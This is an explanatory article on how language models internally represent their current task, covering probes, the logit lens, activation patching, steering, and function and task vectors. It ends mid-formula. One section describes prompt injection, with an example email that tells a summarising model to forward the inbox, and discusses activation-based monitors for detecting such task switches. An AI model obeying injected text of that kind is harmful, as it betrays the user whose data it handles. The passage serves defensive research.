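# How multitask models internally represent which task they are performing

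## What it means for a model to represent its task

A large language model can translate a sentence, summarise a document, answer a factual question or make a noun plural, all with the same weights (the numbers set by training). A task here is a mapping from inputs to outputs that someone can ask the model to carry out. The model's representation of its task is whatever inside the network determines which mapping it applies at a given moment. The study of such representations is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

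The right output for the query "Egypt" is "Cairo" if the task is to name a country's capital, "Égypte" if it is to translate into French, and "Egypts" if it is to form a plural. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested open models on more than 40 simple tasks, including these three. Such experiments usually set the task by putting a few worked examples before the query. After "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →" the natural continuation is "Cairo", and after "house → maison, dog → chien, Egypt →" it is "Égypte". Picking up a task from examples like these, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), uses the term for instructions as well as examples.) The query and the weights are the same in both cases, so something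 the model computes between prompt and output must differ.

### How a transformer computes its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

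Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position. The running total is the residual stream. For one position, Todd and colleagues write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head number $j$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything that any head or perceptron added along the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless some layer removes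 it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $t$, a head compares a "query" vector, computed from the residual stream at $t$, with a "key" vector from each position up to and including $t$. The comparisons give a set of weights $A_{ts}$ that are positive and add up to one, and the head's output is

$$a_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} W_V h_s$$

The $A_{ts}$ determine where the head copies from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. A multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. It expands the vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

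At the end, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The model emits a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The arrow after "Egypt" starts out as the same embedding whichever examples came before it, and the perceptrons at that position have no access to the examples. The design alone therefore implies that attention heads brought in whatever distinguishes the capitals run from the translation run there. Under this architecture, they could bring in either a finished description of the task or raw material from the examples that later layers turn into one.

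### Input, activations and weights

Information about the task can sit in three places, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The task is most visible in the input text. For example, a person can read the examples in a prompt and see that they pair countries with capitals. But very different texts can set the same task, and a long prompt may contain several instructions, so a reader cannot always tell from the text alone which one the model will follow.

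The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular input: the residual stream, the head outputs and the perceptron outputs. They change with the prompt. When researchers say that a model represents its current task, they are normally referring to its activations.

The weights are the same for every prompt until someone trains the model further. They hold the ability to do each task, including whatever links "Egypt" to "Cairo" and to "Égypte", but in a multitask model they do not by themselves determine which task the model performs. Fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) can move that choice into the weights, so a model fine-tuned only on translation may translate a bare "Egypt" with no examples.

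The distinction affects which safeguards work. Someone who diverts a model through its input leaves the weights unchanged, so a check that the model file is unaltered will pass. A filter on the text, however, cannot detect a change to the weights.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Almost any activation that depends on the prompt will differ between the capitals run and the translation run, so a difference alone is not enough to call an activation a representation of the task. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman gives four stricter conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that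 behaviour.

"Information" here means mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

$H(z)$ is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the feature $z$, and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the state $R$ is known. If the three Egypt tasks are equally likely, the uncertainty about the task is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. A state that fully identifies the task provides all 1.58 bits of information, while one that only separates translation from the other two provides about 0.92 bits.

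Something can easily carry information about a thing without representing it, which is why the other conditions are there. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses the map to guide their behaviour towards the ink.

Harding, whose 2023 criteria Yetman quotes, also requires that the state could be wrong. Yetman rejects this condition because the same map can support reliable success or reliable failure, depending on the procedure that uses it. The possibility of error matters for tasks whichever definition is right. For example, a prompt may call for the capital of Egypt while the state at the last token fits translation into French, and the model will then output "Égypte". That would be task substitution, in which a model carries out a different task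 from the one its user or operator set.

### Reading activations: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for the Egypt tasks, they would run the model on many prompts, save the activation $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer and position, label each one with its task, and fit

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

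so that $\hat{y}$ assigns most of its probability to the right label. They then test it on activations that played no part in the fitting. If it does well, the activations contain information about the task in a form that a linear function can extract.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large nonlinear probe might work out the task from partial information in the activation, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's own computation rather than the model's representation. As a further safeguard, researchers can train the probe on a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the accuracy may come from the probe's own capacity. A probe's failure is also weak evidence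 that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate activation,

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

and so gives the tokens that the model would favour if computation stopped at layer $\ell$. Applied layer by layer, it could show "Cairo" climbing the ranking. Barez and colleagues note its main weakness, which is that middle layers may organise information differently from the last one, so the decoded tokens can mislead. For the study of tasks there is a further awkwardness: the lens returns vocabulary items, and "Cairo" is an answer to a task. An activation could fix the task well before any answer becomes legible, and no single token need stand for "name the capital".

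### Why a readable property may be an unused one

A probe is separate from the model researchers attach it to, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, describes this as one of the method's main limitations.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes the hidden values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. Its output is the second hidden value, and the other two have zero weight. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the third hidden value recovers $k$ perfectly, but changing that value from 4 to 7 leaves the output at 9. The network does depend on $k$, but only through the second value, so the copy that the probe reads has no effect on the output. A transformer could likewise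 hold one copy of the task that a probe can read and use a different copy to compute its output.

Trained networks can also encode information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. Probes could still recover tense from the encoders' representations when tested on both past- and present-tense sentences, partly because the encoders' initial word vectors already contained it.

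A probe can also rely on a feature that only correlates with the task. If every translation prompt in the training set uses arrows and every capitals prompt uses colons, a probe trained to identify the task may detect only the punctuation.

One remedy is to remove what the probe found and see whether behaviour changes. For a probe with a single direction $w$, amnesic probing replaces the activation $h$ with

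$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which deletes the component of $h$ along $w$. If the model then gets worse at the task, the deleted component probably mattered. If nothing happens, the conclusion is less clear, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a redundant copy elsewhere may have kept the behaviour going.

### Changing activations: patching and steering

Patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For the Egypt tasks, an experimenter would run the model on a source prompt with capitals examples and save its activations. They would then run it on a destination prompt with translation examples that ends in "Egypt →", overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. They would compare the probabilities of "Cairo" and "Égypte"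 with those of the unpatched run, then repeat for other layers, positions and heads.

If the source and patched prompts both end in "Egypt →", a late activation may carry the word "Cairo", and patching it in transfers the answer rather than the task. Li and colleagues avoid this by extracting activations from prompts with unrelated dummy queries. If the source ends in "Peru →", for example, and the patched run produces "Cairo", the activation carried the task, whereas "Lima" would show that it carried the answer.

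Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching tests different things depending on its direction. Copying an activation from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted prompt into the working one tests whether the original activation was necessary. If the model needs two heads to do a task, restoring only one does not recover the behaviour, but breaking either one impairs it. If either head is enough alone, restoring one recovers the behaviour and breaking one has no effect. Real transformers contain this kind of redundancy, including backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, so a patch that changes nothing does not prove that a component plays no role.

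If patching an activation changes the output, that activation has an effect, at least on the prompts the researchers compared, but there may be other routes to the same output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that an activation is the mechanism just because intervening on it changes the behaviour.

Steering adds a vector to the activations:

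$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation over prompts for one task minus the average over prompts for another. If adding $v$ to a bare "Egypt →", with no examples, yields "Cairo", and the same $v$ turns "Peru →" into "Lima", then the vector was sufficient to set the task in that context. (The function vector of Todd and colleagues, built from the outputs of a few attention heads, is a vector of this kind.) The weights still do the work of finding the capital.

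Sufficiency has limits as evidence. A patch inserts a state that the model computed, but a steering vector can have any direction and strength, and may push the activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Switching a task and noticing the switch

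Whether a small input can switch a model's task depends on how the model represents that task. In prompt injection, text inside the data acts as an instruction and diverts the model from its assigned task. For example, a model assigned to summarise emails might read one containing a sentence that tells it to forward the inbox somewhere. If one compact state sets the task, replacing that state might be enough to switch it. But a researcher who steers a model writes a vector directly into its activations, while an attacker usually controls only some of the text. Even if a single vector can switch the task, a short sentence may not be able to produce that vector.

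The second question is whether a monitor reading the activations could detect that the model has switched tasks. The objection that a probe may find information the model doesn't use matters less here. As Barez and colleagues observe, a detector only needs the information to be present, so an unused trace of the switch works as well as the state that drives the output. But the trace must still accompany the switch on new prompts, tasks and attacks, and a detector that had learned to recognize punctuation instead would fail on these.

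Researchers often score such detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a run with a switched task) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC does not reflect how rare positive cases are, which can matter a great deal in deployment. At a given threshold, a detector might catch 99% of switched runs and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones. If one run in 10,000 is switched, then in a million runs it would catch 99 of the 100 switched runs and raise 9,999 false alarms.

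## Extracting a task as a single vector

In 2023, two concurrent studies found that a single vector taken from a prompt with examples can make a language model do the same task on a prompt without examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the model's whole state at a single token. Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of a few selected attention heads. Later studies have mostly used one of these procedures or a close variant, and their results depend a good deal on the model.

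### Overwriting the state at the last token

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about in-context learning. If $S$ stands for the examples, $x$ for the query and $T([S, x])$ for the model's output, they proposed that the computation splits into two steps:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The first step, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the examples into a vector $\theta$ that does not depend on the query. The second step, $f$, applies $\theta$ to the query without using the examples again. The transformer architecture does not guarantee this separation, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

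Their test uses two runs. The first prompt might be "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query. The experimenters save the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer $L$ and call it $\theta$. The second prompt is just "Corn →". When the model reaches layer $L$, they overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers run. If the output is "Yellow", $\theta$ carried the colour task.

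Overwriting the arrow also erases any information about "Corn" stored there in the first $L$ layers. The model can still answer because later layers can attend to the position of "Corn", which the patch doesn't change.

Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter, translating a word or naming a capital. They used LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), GPT-J and three sizes of Pythia. They chose $L$ by checking every layer on separate development data, and an intermediate layer always worked best. Across the models, the patched runs reached about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with examples. With neither the patch nor the examples, accuracy was 10–20%.

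In a further experiment, the researchers left the examples in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples of "next letter" and a vector for "uppercase", it followed the vector 77% of the time. So a vector patched in at one position can mostly override the examples in the prompt.

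However, the vector $\theta$ is the complete state at the arrow, so it could contain a lot besides the task. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the dummy query, and found that the vectors clustered by task. But this clustering doesn't show which part of the state causes the model to perform the task, or which components of the model put it there.

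### Scoring heads and adding up the best

Todd and colleagues began by averaging the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and adding the average to a prompt with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads responsible for this effect.

First, they average each head's output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of ordinary prompts for task $t$. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$,

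$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next, they spoil some prompts by shuffling the answers, which gives something like "France → Tokyo, Japan → Lima, Egypt →". They run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and record the probability of the correct answer $y$, here "Cairo". Then they run it again with a single head's output replaced by that head's average from the ordinary prompts. The gain in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

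$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Averaging over the set $\tilde P_t$ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

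The heads with the highest scores form a set $\mathcal{A}$ (not to be confused with the $\mathcal{A}$ of Hendel and colleagues). The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

To use $v_t$, the experimenters add it to the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token of a new prompt. The heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks, so $v_t$ does too.

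All heads write into the same residual stream, so their outputs are vectors in the same space. This means outputs from different layers can be summed and added at a single layer. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average output back at its own layer in GPT-J, and this typically reached the same peak accuracy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has three heads and performs two tasks, capitals and French translation. On one shuffled capitals prompt, the correct answer has probability 0.10, and replacing head A's output raises it to 0.40, an effect of 0.30. On a second shuffled prompt the effect is 0.24, so head A's average effect for capitals is 0.27. The same calculation gives the other average effects. The last column shows each head's average output on ordinary capitals prompts, shortened to two numbers.

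| Head (invented) | Effect, capitals | Effect, translation | AIE | Average output, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | (2, 1) |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | (0, 5) |
| C | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | (−1, 3) |

If the experimenters keep two heads, they keep A and C. The function vector for capitals is then (2, 1) + (−1, 3) = (1, 4). Head B has the largest output of the three, but they leave it out because replacing it barely changes the answer.

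Real effects are much smaller than these. The strongest head in GPT-J has an average indirect effect of about 0.053, meaning it raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points. The method scores heads one at a time, so it can miss heads that help only in combination.

### Results in GPT-J and Llama 2

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues computed the head averages from 100 ordinary prompts per task, each with ten examples. They ranked the heads on 18 tasks, using 25 shuffled prompts per task. They kept 10 of the model's 448 heads because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around that number. For Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 of 5,120. They then added the vector about a third of the way up the network, at layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B.

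The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

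These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the 57.5% means that the vector recovers somewhat more than half of what the examples achieve in GPT-J. Without this filter, GPT-J's accuracy was only slightly lower, and only on a few tasks. The shuffled prompts start from a higher baseline, probably because their mismatched pairs still show what kind of word the answer should be.

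Adding the average residual stream instead of the function vector gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy on prompts without examples. This isn't a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because they overwrite the old state rather than add to it, and they search for the best layer.

Accuracy was lower on another 34 tasks, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect when the task was to give a synonym, identify sentiment, lowercase a first letter or name an athlete's sport.

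Todd and colleagues extracted all their vectors from prompts in a "Q: … A: …" layout, so they also tested them on 20 other layouts, such as "input: … output: …". On GPT-J prompts without examples, the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between layouts (a standard deviation of 16.7 points). On prompts with shuffled examples, it raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2%.

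They then tested the vectors in ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generated. After 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of producing an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. The rate reached 52.7% even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where a synonym would be the correct completion. Results varied with the sentence, and the past-tense vector reached 67.2% in one and 16.1% in another. The English–French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after it had translated the word, so that vector had captured more than word-by-word translation.

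### Why the effect fades in late layers

The vector works best in early and middle layers. Its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way up the network and is close to zero near the top. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after about layer 48 of 80.

This makes sense if the vector only specifies the task, and later layers have to combine it with the query and look up the answer. If the experimenter adds the vector too late, those layers have already run.

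The alternative is that the vector is a fixed shift in word space that carries each country to its capital. In that case it should work just as well near the top, because the residual stream would pass the shift straight through to the output. Todd and colleagues rule this out for antonyms with a short argument. Suppose that adding $v$ to the embedding of "big" gives "small". Since the task is symmetric, adding $v$ to "small" must give "big":

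$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

So $v$ is zero and the two words are the same, which is a contradiction. No fixed shift can therefore do the task. Since one fixed function vector still triggers it in both directions, the remaining layers must be doing something nonlinear.

Overwriting seems to behave differently from adding. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested both 2023 methods on GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B. When the task was to pick out the negation word in a sentence, function vectors worked best in middle layers and overwriting worked best in late ones. They suggest that a replacement can correct what earlier layers have computed, while an added vector cannot. That is plausible, but late overwriting may instead have worked by copying an answer from the source prompt. The answer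 was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a late state that carried over the word "not" would often have been right.

### What the nearest words reveal

Researchers can inspect a function vector by applying the logit lens to it and reading off the highest-ranked words. In GPT-J, these are "cards", "stocks" and "helmets" for the plural vector; "received", "changed" and "killed" for the past-tense vector; and "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for the capitals vector. The words for the antonym vector suggest reversal in general ("negate", "wrong", "counterpart"), and those for the English-to-French vector are meaningless fragments.

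So for most tasks, the words identify the kind of output. Hendel and colleagues sometimes found words that name the task itself, such as "capital" for the capitals task in LLaMA 13B, even though the prompts did not contain those words.

To test whether the vector works only by making certain words more likely, Todd and colleagues used optimisation to build a new vector with nearly the same probabilities for the original's top 100 words. Without examples, the original scored 48.2% on antonyms and 83.2% on capitals, while the copy scored 4.8% and 58.1%. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary raised the copy's score on antonyms to 39.6% but lowered its score on capitals to 29.0%. Two vectors with nearly identical readouts can thus have quite different effects, so the original must contain something that the list of words doesn't capture.

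The vector's effect on actual outputs also supports this. For the query "South Africa", the capitals vector raised the log-probability of "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", by 4.7, but raised that of "London", one of the vector's own top words, by only 1.3.

In newer models the words can be even less informative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. It used a simpler method to compute the vectors, subtracting the average residual stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. Some of the vectors reached more than 90% accuracy on plurals, past tense or English to Spanish, yet their top 50 words were mostly junk such as "aber" and "oman". This result is stronger than the earlier one, which Nadaf takes it to confirm, because the plural and past-tense vectors of Todd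 and colleagues did decode to the right kind of word. The change in method or models could explain the difference.

### Adding vectors to compose tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it may be possible to build a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to get a fourth task, the capital of the last country:

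$$v^*_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The table compares this composed vector with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task, and with the examples themselves. The results include all queries, not only those the model could already answer.

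| Task on the last item | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capital | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Past tense | GPT-J | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Past tense | Llama 2 70B | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| French translation | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| French translation | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In the most striking case, GPT-J does almost twice as well with the composed vector as with ten examples. GPT-J may have trouble inferring the combined task from examples but be able to do each part separately, in which case adding the vectors for the parts would avoid the problem. The composed vector failed for translation in both models, even though they could translate when given examples. Composition can also do poorly in a larger model. In Llama 2 13B, the composed vector for capitals scored 37%, about half as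 much as the extracted one.

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when choosing a word and transforming it are separate mechanisms. All their combinations have this form, so they provide little evidence about whether adding the vectors for two transformations, such as "translate" and "make plural", would work.

### How well the methods work on newer models

The 2023 experiments covered only a handful of models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tense, capitals and translation in both directions. For each model-task pair, they compared accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example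 accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Overwriting the last token | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings use the same number of heads as Todd and colleagues and add the vector at its original strength, but the figures still use the best layer for each pair. For the tuned row, Da Silva and colleagues tried up to eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, or about 2,000 combinations in a 32-layer model. They report the best score on only 50 test words, which they acknowledge is optimistic. Even so, in about a quarter of cases the vector recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy.

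The number of heads used to build the vector matters a lot. On the capitals task, GPT-J comes close to its best result with only two heads. Mistral 7B (version 0.3) needs at least 128 for the vector to have an effect and keeps improving up to 512, which is half of all its heads. A vector built from half a model's heads is hard to describe as the output of a small, specialised group. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important heads also vary from task to task, which undermines the idea of one shared set.

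On average, function vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but overwriting worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layers, heads, vocabularies and other design features and found no clear pattern that predicts which models respond. Overwriting worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models with at least 13 billion parameters.

When a task vector fails on a model, the extraction method may be at fault, which makes failures hard to interpret. The Gemma family is an example. Da Silva and colleagues found function vectors especially weak in Gemma 2 27B. Li and colleagues reproduced the main function-vector results on Qwen3 models but could not get the vectors to work without examples on Gemma 3. Yet Nadaf's mean-difference vectors worked very well on Gemma 2 9B, with near-perfect accuracy on plurals. *How Few-Shot Examples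 Add Up* (2026), which extracts a separate vector from each prompt to study how the examples combine, also applied the original head ranking to Gemma 2 models, keeping 20 heads in the smaller two and 70 in the 27B version.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) rank heads without patching, which takes less compute. They compare each head's average output on task prompts with the output predicted from its typical behaviour on ordinary text, and keep the heads with the largest difference. This method needs one forward pass per prompt, and on six tasks in GPT-J and Gemma 2 2B it worked about as well as the causal ranking.

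Nadaf's results vary by model family and by task. Vectors for naming a word's category (such as "fruit" for "apple") reached 90% in base Gemma 2 but 8.5% in base Llama 3.1. Capitalisation vectors worked moderately to well in Llama and Gemma and almost never in Mistral. A model's vectors worked best on tasks it could already do fairly well without examples, which fits the view that the vector selects an ability the weights already hold.

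Nadaf also tested whether a vector extracted from one wording of a task works on another, using eight wordings per task. In the base version of Llama 3.1, switching to a different wording left antonym accuracy at 74% but lowered English-to-Spanish accuracy from 83% to 66%. The test was made easier by the prompts, which all named their task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the vector was strengthening a task that the text already requested. Adding the vector improved accuracy on these prompts by an average of 25 to 41 points, depending on the model.

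Bigger changes in prompt format alter the extracted vector more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts that were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt were very similar even when the relations differed.

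The format of the examples used to extract a vector also affected the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym and English–French examples and ended with the query "salty". An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors that Todd and colleagues moved between layouts all came from open-ended English prompts, so their tests could not have revealed this effect.

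Nearly all of these tasks also have answers of a word or two. Yanaka and Yamamoto tried a harder task, identifying which part of a sentence a negation applies to. In GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, both methods recovered between 0% and 50% of the answers that the models got right with ten examples, compared with 80–90% for finding the negation word. The gap might arise because the output is longer, because the models don't represent scope clearly, or because some tasks need more than one vector, a possibility that a later section discusses.

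## How attention heads build the task vector from examples

The heads that make up a function vector already encode the task in their outputs at the last token. In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", that information must have come from the two example pairs. To trace how it reaches the last token, researchers cut connections between positions in the prompt and check whether the model can still answer.

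### From the examples to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Gemma 2 2B. They chose five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B receives from A with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head.

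They first restricted the flow of information to the most direct route, from each input to its own answer ("France" to "Paris") and from the answers and the query to the final arrow. With this route alone, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation.

The missing information passed from earlier examples to later ones. Bakalova and colleagues restored links from inputs to later inputs and from answers to later answers, choosing a separate set of links for each task. Links between neighbouring examples were enough for every task except capitalisation. With the chosen links restored and ten examples given, the model reached at least 90% of its normal accuracy on all five tasks. The same links worked equally well in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

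Attention heads seem to build the task vector in two stages. In the lower half of the network, each example's representation takes in information from earlier examples, a step Bakalova and colleagues call contextualisation. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads gather the results at the last token, which is the final arrow in the prompt. Most of the function-vector heads belong to this second stage and carry information from the answers to that arrow.

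The information the arrow token receives from the answers concerns the task rather than particular words. The model still answered correctly when the researchers replaced this information with activations from other examples of the same task, but it mostly failed when the replacements came from mismatched pairs.

### One vector as a sum of contributions

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examines the gathering stage more closely. To isolate example $i$, the researchers block the last token's attention to everything except that example and the query. They then compute the function vector for this single prompt and call it $v_i$. After doing this for all $n$ examples, they use least squares to fit the vector from the unblocked prompt as a weighted sum:

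$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position $i$ in the list of examples has one weight $w_i$, which is the same for every prompt in the batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted vector has a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. The fit explains at least 87.5% of the variance on average (R²). The fitted vector also recovers most of the real vector's effect when injected into prompts without examples.

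This result is partly expected, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. But those weights can differ between heads and prompts, and blocking attention in one layer changes what the last token computes in the next. One fixed weight per position might therefore have fit poorly. The fit also held when the researchers cut the links between examples, though the weights changed.

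### Attention to the informative examples

Some examples identify the task more clearly than others. "Put → put" fits both "form the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. The researchers built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one and measured how the function-vector heads divided their attention among the examples.

On ordinary prompts, these heads mostly favour recent examples, and contextualisation evens this out as the prompt gets longer. On ambiguous prompts, they favour the unambiguous examples. In one past-tense test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 32% of the attention to examples when the links between examples were cut, and 61% with the links intact. Equal attention would have given them 30%, which is about what they got without the links, so nearly all of the preference in these prompts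 came from contextualisation. In prompts with five examples, the heads showed some preference even without the links.

More attention to good examples ought to produce a better vector, but contextualisation also changes the content that heads copy. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model with and without links between examples and then mixed the runs. Queries and keys (where a head looks) could come from one run, and values (what it copies) from the other. For each of the four combinations, they extracted a vector and measured its accuracy when injected. These invented figures show how the comparison works:

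| | Values without links | Values with links |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without links | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys with links | 60% | 70% |

Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy, with $a = 1$ if the queries and keys come from the run with links and $b = 1$ if the values do. The share of the gain due to where heads look is

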